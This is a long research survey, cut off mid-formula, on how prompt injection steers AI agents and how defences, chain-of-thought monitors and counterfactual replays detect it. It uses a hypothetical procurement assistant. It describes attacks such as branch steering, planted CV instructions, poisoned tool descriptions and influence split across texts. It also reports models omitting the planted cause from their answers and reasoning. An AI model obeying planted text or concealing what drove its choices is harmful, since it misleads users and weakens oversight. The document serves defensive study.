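A computer-checked proof by Dongol shows that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could trigger. The theorem covers anything the model might do, on three main conditions: each planted instruction produces a single call, when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses, and the attacker sees the messages and their order but not their timing. If the agent reads the email before its sending tool is locked, an injected message can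 go out in between.

The monitor that provides this guarantee prevents the agent from reading an email and then replying to it. The reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the same ability, so the standard doesn't measure this loss, and even a monitor that blocks every call would meet it.

A reference agent is a promising way to separate harmful influence from ordinary influence, but this version would not settle the officer's case. Dongol's theory deals with leaks and leaves out tool poisoning, agents that choose each call as they go along, and attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything. The comparison can also fail because a reference agent that never obeys outside text may still treat it as true. The false claim about Relecloud's security certificate contains no command, so the reference agent might choose Relecloud too.

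### Steering between permitted options

A plan fixed in advance restricts an agent more tightly than a list of permissions, but outsiders can still steer the choices the plan leaves open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for what the agent might find, such as a cookie notice to dismiss. A web page cannot add actions to this plan, but it can affect which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call deliberate manipulation of this choice "branch steering". In their example, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, and clicking on it takes the agent to the attacker's website. The agent is still following its plan, which allows it to click on a cookie notice.

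Zingrillo and colleagues tested 74 attacks. Of these, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent that decides each step as it goes, and 65 succeeded against the agent with the fixed plan. Restricting the agent to planned actions did almost nothing to stop attacks that used those actions.

COBRA, which also limits the destinations and arguments of each branch, stopped all of these attacks and kept 97% of its usefulness on undisturbed tasks. It succeeded because the attacks in the benchmark aim at outcomes that the user did not authorise. As Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge, checking a request against these limits does not establish whether the condition for taking a branch is true. Suppose the officer's plan is to open an account with whichever supplier holds the certificate, and both suppliers are on the permitted list. The false claim on the website then sends the agent down Relecloud's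 branch, and the request satisfies every limit. When permission for an action depends on a fact that only an untrusted source can supply, COBRA's planner is meant to ask the user. Most facts in a comparison of suppliers are like that, so the officer would have to do much of the research themselves.

Some of the strongest defences explicitly exclude such cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL's designers explicitly left text-to-text attacks out of that threat model. They also demonstrated two side channels through which information can leak from CaMeL even when every action passes its checks.

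*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that re-runs the agent with the outside text toned down. The paper sets aside text-to-text attacks too, such as one that produces a biased paper review. It also excludes tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action that the attacker wants. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can get the agent to do something by adding an item.

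AttriGuard aims to cover cases in which outside content only informs the decision. He et al. give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. If planted text makes the agent email Carol, AttriGuard should catch it. But an attacker who prefers Bob to Alice only has to write the page in another language, and the user's instruction authorises that influence.

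The officer's trial account appears to be covered, because the officer let the web pages inform the choice but not dictate it. If the officer wants only a report, the attack is text-to-text and neither system is meant to stop it. Coverage also depends on the source of the planted text. AttriGuard's threat model gives the attacker control over what tools return, which includes a website with a false claim but not a poisoned tool description or a memory that the assistant loads without calling a tool.

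## Does the agent's answer or written reasoning reveal the influence?

Most users never open an agent's log. They read its final answer and, in some products, the reasoning the model wrote along the way. If planted text led the officer's assistant to email a stranger, the officer might learn of the email from the answer. The officer might also find a reference in the reasoning to a planted memory that made the assistant prefer Relecloud.

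### What final answers leave out

The largest test of final answers was a public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, held with several AI developers and two government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing email makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read, and the user gets an ordinary summary that leaves out the deadline.

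The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked most often on agents that call tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) and programming agents (2.5%).

These rates depend on how often the agent took the harmful action and how often its answer then passed a check for signs of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed in about 53% of those runs. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely took the action, and when it did, its answer passed 23.7% of the time. The pass rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were 37.1% and 41.9%. So the answer often revealed the attack, even though participants were competing to prevent that.

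The true shares may be lower still. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, so they had a reason to submit the attempts whose answers didn't reveal the influence. In 7 of the 41 scenarios, the judges checked only the action. Participants also knew the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off.

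An action can also stay out of the answer without any effort by the attacker. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide successful attacks into overt ones, which the final answer discloses, and covert ones, which it doesn't. Every success is one or the other, so

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

They ran existing attacks on four models in AgentDojo, using 949 pairs of a user's task and a planted task. GPT-4o then judged whether each final answer disclosed the planted task. The table gives the results for two of the attacks, without defences, as percentages of all runs.

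| Model | Important Message, succeeded | Important Message, covert | ChatInject, succeeded | ChatInject, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8 | 34.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 29.7 | 17.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 11.8 | 32.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 1.5 |

On Llama 3.3 70B, ChatInject succeeded more often than Important Message, but a user who read the agent's answers could have noticed nearly all of the successful ChatInject attacks. By the usual success rate, ChatInject would look like the worse threat, even though far more of the Important Message attacks would have gone unnoticed.

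Lee and colleagues examined all 2,087 successful runs of the existing attacks without defences to find out what separates covert runs from overt ones. The rates for each attack and model imply that about 48% of these runs were covert. After carrying out the planted task, the agent wrote its answer at once in 70.9% of the overt runs, but first returned to the user's task in 67.7% of the covert runs. If these percentages weight every run equally, about 68% of the runs in which the agent returned to the user's task were covert, compared with about 29% of the runs in which it didn't.

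Lee and colleagues say this happens because the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. The user therefore reads about the planted task if the agent did it last, but not if the agent finished with the user's own task. The agent may leave out the planted task without trying to hide it. But the order of the tasks can't be the whole explanation, since about three in ten runs in each group didn't fit this pattern.

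These attacks show only the limits of monitors that read the agent's output, because the harmful calls remain in the log. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the judges identified the harmful action from the agent's calls or computer use.

When planted text only tips the choice of supplier, the assistant takes no action outside its task that its answer could report. The officer already knows that the assistant chose Relecloud but needs to know the real reason, and the place to look is the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered.

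### Hints in a quiz

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions the real causes of its answer, researchers first ask it a multiple-choice question. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

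In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

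The measured rate of acknowledgement depended on both the kind of hint and the method of checking. For the main results, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched the reasoning for signs of the hint, such as a mention of the professor, and passed only the unclear cases to three other models. The table gives the percentage of influenced cases in which each method found an acknowledgement.

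| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert believed this was the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

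The two hints that models acknowledged least, according to Claude Sonnet 4, are the most like the officer's case, since a planted memory can look like the assistant's own earlier conclusion and a web page can quote an expert. The two methods differ by more than 43 points for the expert's opinion, probably because a model often mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A monitor could learn about the hint from such reasoning, but not that the hint decided the answer.

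The rates also differ between studies. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, nearly twice the earlier figure. Possible reasons include more explicit hints, a different model version and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that such a rate is not an objective property of a model.

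Final answers revealed much less than reasoning did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests the models suppress the hint when they write the answer. However, the models were instructed to select exactly one option, which called for little explanation.

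A recruitment case shows the same gap in a text where the model did have to give reasons. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B three CVs for a data scientist job. The model chose the best-qualified candidate until Wirth hid an instruction in the CV of a supermarket cashier. It then planned in its reasoning to make the cashier look good and the others look bad. In its recommendation letter, the model did not mention the instruction and argued for the cashier on grounds of "cultural fit", which is hard to check against a CV. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught this easily. However, this is a single demonstration, and Wirth did not measure how often the model behaves this way.

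Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting hints directly into the reasoning of three models changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted text in over 90% of cases with the most extreme hints. If the officer asked the assistant why it chose Relecloud, a convincing explanation would therefore be weak evidence that the memory hadn't influenced the choice.

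### Passing remarks that change a choice

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, studied situations closer to ordinary tasks than a quiz question with a correct answer and a conspicuous hint about it. They asked seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, to make everyday choices, rate people or texts, answer hard quiz questions and write code. They then repeated each task with a small added detail that was irrelevant to the stated criteria. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention that one airline has been criticised for its treatment of workers.

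In the everyday choices, each remark counted against the option the model had picked without it. The models switched options in 31% to 53% of cases. A monitor based on GPT-5, which had been told which detail to look for, read the reasoning behind each switch and detected the influence in only 16% of them.

Duzan and Stickland also delivered the same influence as a direct instruction from the user to act on the detail and not mention it. For each method of delivery, the table shows the percentage of changed results in which the monitor detected the influence.

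| Task | Passing detail | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two everyday options | 16 | 62 |
| Rating of an essay, job candidate, patient or piece of creative writing | 57 | 68 |
| Hard quiz, with all example answers in a telling position | 5 for six models, 75 for Grok 3 Mini | 60 |
| Choice of a software library for a program | 93 | 94 |

The models often revealed the instruction in their reasoning even though it told them to keep quiet. A planted command may therefore be easier to find in an agent's reasoning than a slanted description, which gives the model nothing to obey. The choice of a library is an exception, possibly because a model regards a colleague's preference or a concern about the library's developers as a proper reason for a technical choice and so writes it down.

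Well-meant instructions from a developer made detection harder. An instruction in the system prompt to focus on practical factors such as price and convenience reduced detection in the everyday choices from 16% to 5%, while the models switched almost as often as before. In the rating tasks, a similar instruction reduced detection from 57% to 25%. In many of the missed cases, the models discussed the detail in their reasoning and explicitly dismissed it, but their ratings had changed anyway. A developer who read only the reasoning might conclude that the instruction had removed the bias.

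*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how a detail can have such an effect without appearing in the text. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which point to raise next and whether the point favours one option or another. A hidden cue can slightly bias these choices while every sentence remains plausible. The officer's assistant might begin with customer support because Relecloud does well there, and give less space to outages. A monitor looking for false statements or bad logic would find neither.

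Reasoning can also stay nearly the same when the conclusion changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. Excluding sentences that attributed the answer to a source, the two reasoning texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, although some other models had too few cases to judge.

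### Influence that needs written steps

Several researchers think these results understate how useful reasoning is to monitors. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can record everything that happens inside a model. In their experiments, allowing more computation raised the share of hints that models mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings. But the distinction matters little if the reasoning omits the cause a monitor needs to detect.

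In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as an account of its thinking. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it. But it may need the scratchpad for a task with many steps that depend on one another, and a monitor can then read what it writes there.

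In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models by replacing simple hints with ones the model had to work out. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, extended the test to 11 models from six families. They measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, compared with how often it picked the same option without a hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required calculation, it was at most 5 points, and models that followed them wrote out the calculation.

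This may partly be because the models seldom followed the complex hints. Dhoot and Hao point out that a model might ignore such a hint because it can't work it out or because it is less inclined to use it. In a further experiment with five kinds of coded hint, no model concealed more than 30% of the hints it followed, even when it could decode them without writing anything. This gives some reassurance, but a model that writes out its reasoning by habit rather than necessity could lose the habit in training.

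Duzan and Stickland tried the same idea on everyday choices. They split the damaging fact about an option into a chain of smaller facts and scattered them through the prompt, so the model had to connect them. Detection rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% with Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% with Grok 3 Mini. Six links were enough to make most models reason in writing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. More capable models may therefore need to write down less of what influences them.

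*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* accepts that hidden cues may produce some harmful behaviour but argues that they can't support complex scheming, because a model would have to do that in writing. This is convincing for harms that require planning, but steering an agent's choice of supplier doesn't require any. Even if the agent writes pages of reasoning to compare suppliers, a line in its memory that calls Relecloud the best supplier can influence the choice in one step. The argument applies only when the influence itself needs written steps, and a long task doesn't ensure that it does.

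### Text that an agent reads during a task

The hints in these experiments reached the model in its prompt, often as the user's own words, but an agent is more likely to meet planted text on a page it opens partway through a task. Writing out its reasoning doesn't stop such text from influencing it. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents based on 17 models choose between two products in an online shop and write down their thoughts before each action. Adding one line to a product page, such as a claim that the product was a best seller, shifted their choices. The agents often responded three to ten times as strongly as people did to such lines, and to prices, ratings and the order of the products.

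Duzan and Stickland's 16% is probably optimistic for this setting. Their monitor was told which detail to look for, while a monitor of the officer's assistant would have to pick out one sentence from everything the assistant had read. It might also receive less of the reasoning. Anthropic supplied only a summary for the Claude models in the experiment, for example.

Reasoning that mentions the cause of a choice may still look innocent. A model that relies on a leaked answer key in a quiz is plainly doing something wrong, but an agent comparing suppliers ought to mention that Relecloud holds the certificate the company requires. If the certificate was made up on a planted web page, the agent's reasoning includes the true cause of its choice, but a monitor that doesn't check the claim has no reason to flag it. The planted memory is easier to recognise, as long as the assistant mentions where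 its preference came from.

Incomplete reasoning can still help an investigator. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that uses an agent's reasoning and tool calls to trace an injected action back to the text that caused it, and it works less well without the reasoning. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that began in one session and took effect in a later one, the system found the right point of entry more than 85% of the time. But the system looks for departures from what the user intended, and the assistant was doing what the officer had asked when it opened a trial account with Relecloud.

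## Can running the agent again without the text expose its influence?

A complete log of the officer's run doesn't show what the assistant would have recommended without the planted memory. But an investigator who has the log and the same model can restore the context as it was just before the recommendation, delete the planted line and run the model again. This counterfactual test provides a second run to compare with the first, which a monitor of single runs lacks.

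It also lets an investigator replay a choice many times, even one that a company may make only once, such as choosing a cloud supplier. The replays can reuse the stored results of earlier tool calls, and they do not affect the outside world as long as nobody executes the calls the model proposes.

Several defences run a test of this kind automatically, before the agent acts. They differ in what they change for the second run.

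### Replaying one step with weaker text

AttriGuard starts from the idea that a user's request should be the main cause of an agent's actions, while outside text should supply facts and details. It therefore doesn't delete the outside text, which the agent may need for its task, but tries to remove the text's power to command. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard takes four steps:

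1. A second model rewrites the newest tool results. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and direct address into reported speech, so that an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending one. A stricter setting also removes claims that one step is necessary for another.
2. AttriGuard builds a second context from the user's request, the agent's earlier actions word for word, and the rewritten results.
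3. The agent proposes its next call again, this time from the second context.
4. If the original call reappears, AttriGuard lets it run. Otherwise the agent gets an empty result and a warning to concentrate on the user's task.

The second step keeps the agent's past actions the same in the replay, so that a difference in the next call more likely comes from the rewriting. If the agent started over, it might open pages in a different order or divide the work differently, and after ten steps the two runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the outside text.

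However, pinning hides influence that worked through earlier steps. Suppose a web page led the assistant to look up only Relecloud's strengths and write a note calling it the favourite. The note and the look-ups remain in the replayed history, so the assistant may well choose Relecloud again even without the page. The replay measures only what the page adds at the last step, which can be much less than its total effect.

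AttriGuard also needs a rule for what counts as the same call. An agent that emails a summary will rarely word it the same way twice, so requiring identical calls would block legitimate emails. AttriGuard requires the same tool and accepts the call if the arguments are identical. If they differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task, given what the agent proposed in the replay. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, both this method and exact matching stopped every attack, but the agent completed 70.6% of ordinary tasks with this method and 64.7% with exact matching. These percentages are consistent with a set of 34 tasks, so the difference is probably only two tasks.

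He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of four fixed attacks to 0%, while the agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks. It used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but Gemini completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 67.4% with AttriGuard.

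The paper's abstract gives the 0% for two benchmarks, but that figure holds only for AgentDojo. On the other, Agent Security Bench, average attack success rates fell from 44–88% to 17–52%, depending on the model. As He and colleagues explain, this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even if the user asked for it.

AttriGuard was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked, saw which calls it blocked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. They succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. The same kind of attacker succeeded in 29.5% to 82.0% of cases against three other defences on Gemini. Raising the limit to 500 attempts brought no further successes against AttriGuard.

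The few successful attacks were all meant to make the agent visit a certain website. A mild hint that the site had more information was enough. Looking for more information is a plausible part of many tasks, and the hint contained no command for the rewriting to weaken. Text that steers a choice of supplier can work the same way.

### Scoring one text at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one part of the context at a time. Their system acts only when the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending a message or writing a file. For the proposed call *Y* and a part *X* of the context *C*, it computes

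Δ(*X*) = ln P(*Y* | *C*) − ln P(*Y* | *C* without *X*),

and divides the result by the length of *Y* in tokens. This is the influence of *X*, measured on a logarithmic scale. The system flags an outside text *S* if

Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ,

where *U* is the user's request and τ is a safety margin, normally zero. In other words, it raises an alarm when the call depends more on the outside text than on the request. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged text, and the agent chooses again.

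CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, because the agent may have adopted the planted idea in that reasoning. Without this deletion, the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that the formula requires, so Kim and colleagues computed the scores with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. The scores therefore measure what would influence Gemma, which may differ from what influenced the agent. The substitution worked well against the attacks they tested. On AgentDojo, the success rate of one standard attack fell from 32.5% to 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 5.1% to 0.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 3 Pro completed also fell, from 92.8% to 86.6%.

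Suppose a supplier's web page raises the probability that the officer's agent opens an account with Relecloud from 50% to 80%. The page's influence is 30 percentage points, and its score is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. The table compares this score with that of the officer's request, using invented probabilities. It leaves out the division by length, which affects all the scores equally.

| What the test removes | Probability of the Relecloud account afterwards | Score |
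|---|---|---|
| The supplier's page, when other pages also name Relecloud | 50% | 0.47 |
| The officer's request | 0.1% | 6.68 |
| The supplier's page, when nothing else names Relecloud | 0.0001% | 13.59 |

In the first case, the page scores far below the request and CausalArmor raises no alarm, although the page has shifted the choice by 30 points. In the last case, CausalArmor raises an alarm because an agent can hardly choose a supplier it has never read about. Neither result depends on whether the page is honest. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) argues that false alarms are the norm when an agent selects from a catalogue. The user's request names no candidate, so the catalogue outweighs it in every decision.

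### Hiding the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the outside text and hides the user's request instead. In the second run, the agent receives all the tool results and a neutral task of summarising them and following any instructions they contain. If the agent makes the same call as before, it didn't need the user's request to make it, so a planted command probably caused the call.

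MELON turns each call into a short description and then into a vector **v**, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It raises an alarm if a call *c* from the original run and any call *h* from the runs with the hidden request satisfy

(**v**(*c*) · **v**(*h*)) / (|**v**(*c*)| |**v**(*h*)|) > 0.8.

It also compares *c* with calls from earlier steps, because an agent with no task of its own may reach the planted command sooner.

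With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. But the agent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 80.4%, and 9.3% of ordinary tasks set off a false alarm. Every false alarm came from a task in which the user had asked the agent to act on instructions in a document, for example to pay a bill that gave the account number. Zhu and colleagues call these real security risks because nobody had verified the documents, even though the user wanted the agent to follow the instructions.

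Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. About 73% of them worked entirely through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls. When the researchers added the agent's text to the comparison, one attack's success rate rose from 1.0% to 17.3%, because two runs can word their text differently even when they make the same harmful call.

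MELON misses the choice of supplier for another reason. In the second run, the agent has only been told to summarise some pages, so it has no reason to open a trial account and makes no matching call. As *Standing, Not Truth* points out, a choice of this kind depends heavily on the user's task. A false claim about a certificate works because the user asked for a supplier that has one.

### How the methods did in a later test

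*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Its own method combines the two kinds of change, running the agent with either the real request or a neutral one, and with either the original outside text or a version without the suspected instructions. The table gives the range of averages across models, with each method's own results on AgentDojo for comparison.

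| Method | Attacks that succeeded, in the method's own paper | Attacks that succeeded, in the later test | Ordinary tasks in which the method intervened, in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% | 1.5% to 7.3% | 20.6% to 25.8% |
| CausalArmor | 0.1% to 0.5% | 12.0% to 13.0% | 45.4% to 66.0% |
| MELON | 0.2% to 1.3% | 1.0% to 1.9% | 14.4% to 23.7% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | – | 2.1% to 5.2% |

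Zhang and colleagues tested competitors of their own method, on different models and partly different attacks. AttriGuard's own test also left out cases outside its scope. The interventions are still worrying, though they don't always spoil the task. With GPT-4o, AttriGuard intervened in a quarter of ordinary tasks, but the share the agent completed fell only from 78.4% to 73.2%.

AgentSentry did less well against attacks designed to defeat it. Two of the 19 attacks that worked on an undefended agent also got past AgentSentry. In both, the outside text gave a plausible but false detail about a recipient and contained no command. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their replays don't show whether such a detail is true.

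### A true price changes the choice too

Suppose the supplier's page raises the probability that the agent chooses Relecloud from 50% to 80% because it states a low price. The agent has done its job if the price is real, but somebody has misled it if the price is false. Deleting the page lowers the probability by 30 points in both cases, because the agent reads the same words. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a change in behaviour doesn't show that text is hostile, since legitimate evidence changes behaviour too.

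More replays don't help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that if an agent has the same information in one situation where an action is right and another where it is wrong, no policy can avoid both kinds of error. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that re-runs the agent on that information. A trusted check, such as the officer's company getting a binding quote from Relecloud, can distinguish the two situations. Replays can still help decide what to check. If removing the price doesn't change the agent's choice but removing the certificate does, the certificate is the claim to verify.

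A monitor needs a rule for how text may properly affect a decision before it can flag an influence as improper. AttriGuard's rule is roughly that text may change a tool call by supplying facts, but not by giving commands. This works well against a planted order to email a stranger. But it can miss a false certificate, because that looks like a fact, or a tool description that praises the tool, because that contains no command.

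A different rewriting could test for slanted wording. In the trials by Buecheler and colleagues, one page gave a product's keep rate and the other gave its rival's equivalent return rate. If an agent's choice changes when both pages use the same wording, the original wording influenced it without benefiting the user. Writing the equivalent version is easy for a percentage but hard for a page of marketing prose, where people may disagree about which parts are facts.

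A monitor could also check whether a source is entitled to affect a given decision, as the title of *Standing, Not Truth* suggests. A supplier's website might be allowed to state its own prices but not to report its rival's security failures. Neither a currency converter's description nor a line that a button on a blog wrote into the assistant's memory should affect which supplier an agent picks. Any influence from such texts is improper, so a counterfactual test can expose the harm without settling whether they are true. This makes the officer's original case one of the easier ones, but the check would still miss a supplier that lies about its own price, because the supplier is entitled to state it.

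### Noise in repeated runs

Running the agent once more without the outside text is often enough to expose an action that doesn't belong to the agent's task. An honest agent would almost never email a company's requirements to a stranger, so if the email disappears in the second run, the text probably caused it.

A single replay without the page can't show whether the page influenced a close choice between two suppliers. Suppose the assistant picked Relecloud and would do so in 50% of runs without the page. It would then pick the rival in half of such replays, whether or not the page influenced the original run. To measure the influence, an investigator has to repeat the choice many times both with and without the page. If neither rate is known beforehand, distinguishing a rate of 80% with the page from 50% without it takes about 50 runs of each kind, with false positive and false negative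 rates of 5%.

He and colleagues reduced the noise by setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next token each time, but they still saw some variation between runs. This setting can also hide influence. If a page raises the probability that the agent chooses Relecloud from 55% to 80%, Relecloud is the most likely choice with or without the page, so the replay shows no change.

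Deleting a text also shortens the context, which may itself affect the choice. *Poisoned into Action* (2026), which studies agents that choose from a fixed set of actions, accounts for this by comparing texts with the same number of words. Its controlled experiments keep the facts fixed and insert neutral text, an opinion, a command or text that bears on the decision's meaning. The paper also tests a safeguard that carries out a decision only if every re-run reaches the same one. This rule suits clear-cut decisions but not close ones. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two suppliers, five independent re-runs will all match its original choice only about 3% of the time, so the safeguard would block nearly all of its choices even when no text has harmfully influenced them.

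### Influences that act together

Removing one text at a time can give misleading results when several texts influence the same choice. Suppose two web pages falsely state that Relecloud holds the required certificate, and either one is enough to convince the agent. Or suppose the agent needs both pages, because one says that a certain certificate number meets the requirement and the other says that Relecloud holds that number. The table shows the probability that the agent chooses Relecloud.

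| Pages in the context | Either page is enough | The agent needs both pages |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Only one | 80% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Measured influence of each page when removed alone | 0 points | 30 points |

In the first case, each page appears to have no influence, although together they shift the choice by 30 points. In the second, the two measurements add up to 60 points, twice the real effect. Shapley values, which come from game theory, would give each page 15 points in both cases by averaging its effect over every order in which the pages could be added. But calculating them exactly requires the agent's probabilities for every combination of texts, and twenty texts have more than a million combinations.

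Kim and colleagues mention such methods as future work and acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence across several texts. They argue that this is hard in practice because even an attack in several parts usually needs one decisive passage to trigger the harmful action. That is plausible for a command to transfer money but less convincing for a choice between suppliers, where many small pieces of praise can add up without any of them being decisive.

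AttriGuard avoids the problem by weakening all the tool results at once, but this doesn't show which of them mattered. AgentSentry checks for a gradual shift over three successive steps. This check helped against attacks that kept the right recipient for a message but led the agent to collect more information than the message needed. Of 48 such attacks, 7 succeeded with the check and 43 without it.

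### Tool descriptions and pure choices

None of these four methods has been shown to work against poisoned tool descriptions. AttriGuard and MELON assume the attacker controls only what tools return, CausalArmor treats the descriptions as trusted, and AgentSentry explicitly excludes malicious ones.

AttriGuard may approve a call that a poisoned tool description has altered, because the description remains in the context during the replay. If the description makes the agent send every email to the wrong address, the replayed email is likely to have the same wrong address, and AttriGuard then counts the original call as confirmed. A proper test would replace the description with a harmless one for the same tool, and repeat this for each tool in the list.

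The methods have also had little testing on choices between legitimate options. AttriGuard's judge is instructed to accept a tool call that is clearly a logical step in the user's task, even if the agent took a different step in the replay. It could therefore accept the account with Relecloud when the replayed agent chose the rival. If the officer wants only a report, AttriGuard passes it on unchecked because it contains no tool call.

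The best evidence that re-running an agent can measure influence on a choice comes from the shopping experiments. Allouah and colleagues ran agents many times while randomly varying badges, prices and positions, and measured how much each one affected the agents' choices, though they didn't present this as a security test. A company could do something similar for a single important decision if it had kept the full context and could still run the same version of the model.

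## Can the influence be read from inside the model?

Measuring influence by re-running the officer's assistant requires comparing many runs. The company that serves the model can also see the numbers the model computes as it reads the context and writes. If planted text leaves a recognisable pattern in those numbers, a detector could raise an alarm during the original run, before the host executes any call.

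### From attention to an alarm

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, it draws information from the tokens already in its context, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. Many small units called heads compute these weights, and each head's weights add up to 1. Suppose an agent is about to write an email address. One head might give a weight of 0.6 to a name in the user's request, 0.3 to a line in a tool's description and 0.1 to everything else. Other heads may distribute their weights differently. Even Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, has 336 heads.

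Wang and colleagues observed that when a poisoned description changed a call, the call's tokens gave that description a lot of attention, although the agent never called the tool. In normal calls, uncalled tools received hardly any. Their detector, MindGuard, turns this observation into an alarm in four steps:

1. It divides the context into the user's query, the description of each tool and the result of each earlier call. It also divides the new call into two parts, the text up to the tool's name and the arguments.
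2. It combines the attention weights from all layers of the model, favouring the middle ones, and removes "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract attention from everywhere although they mean little.
3. For each part of the context, it adds up the squares of the attention weights that run from the call to that part.
4. It divides the total for each uncalled tool by the combined total for the query and the called tool.

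In symbols, if *w*(*s*, *t*) is the total from step 3 for a part *s* of the context and a part *t* of the call, the ratio is

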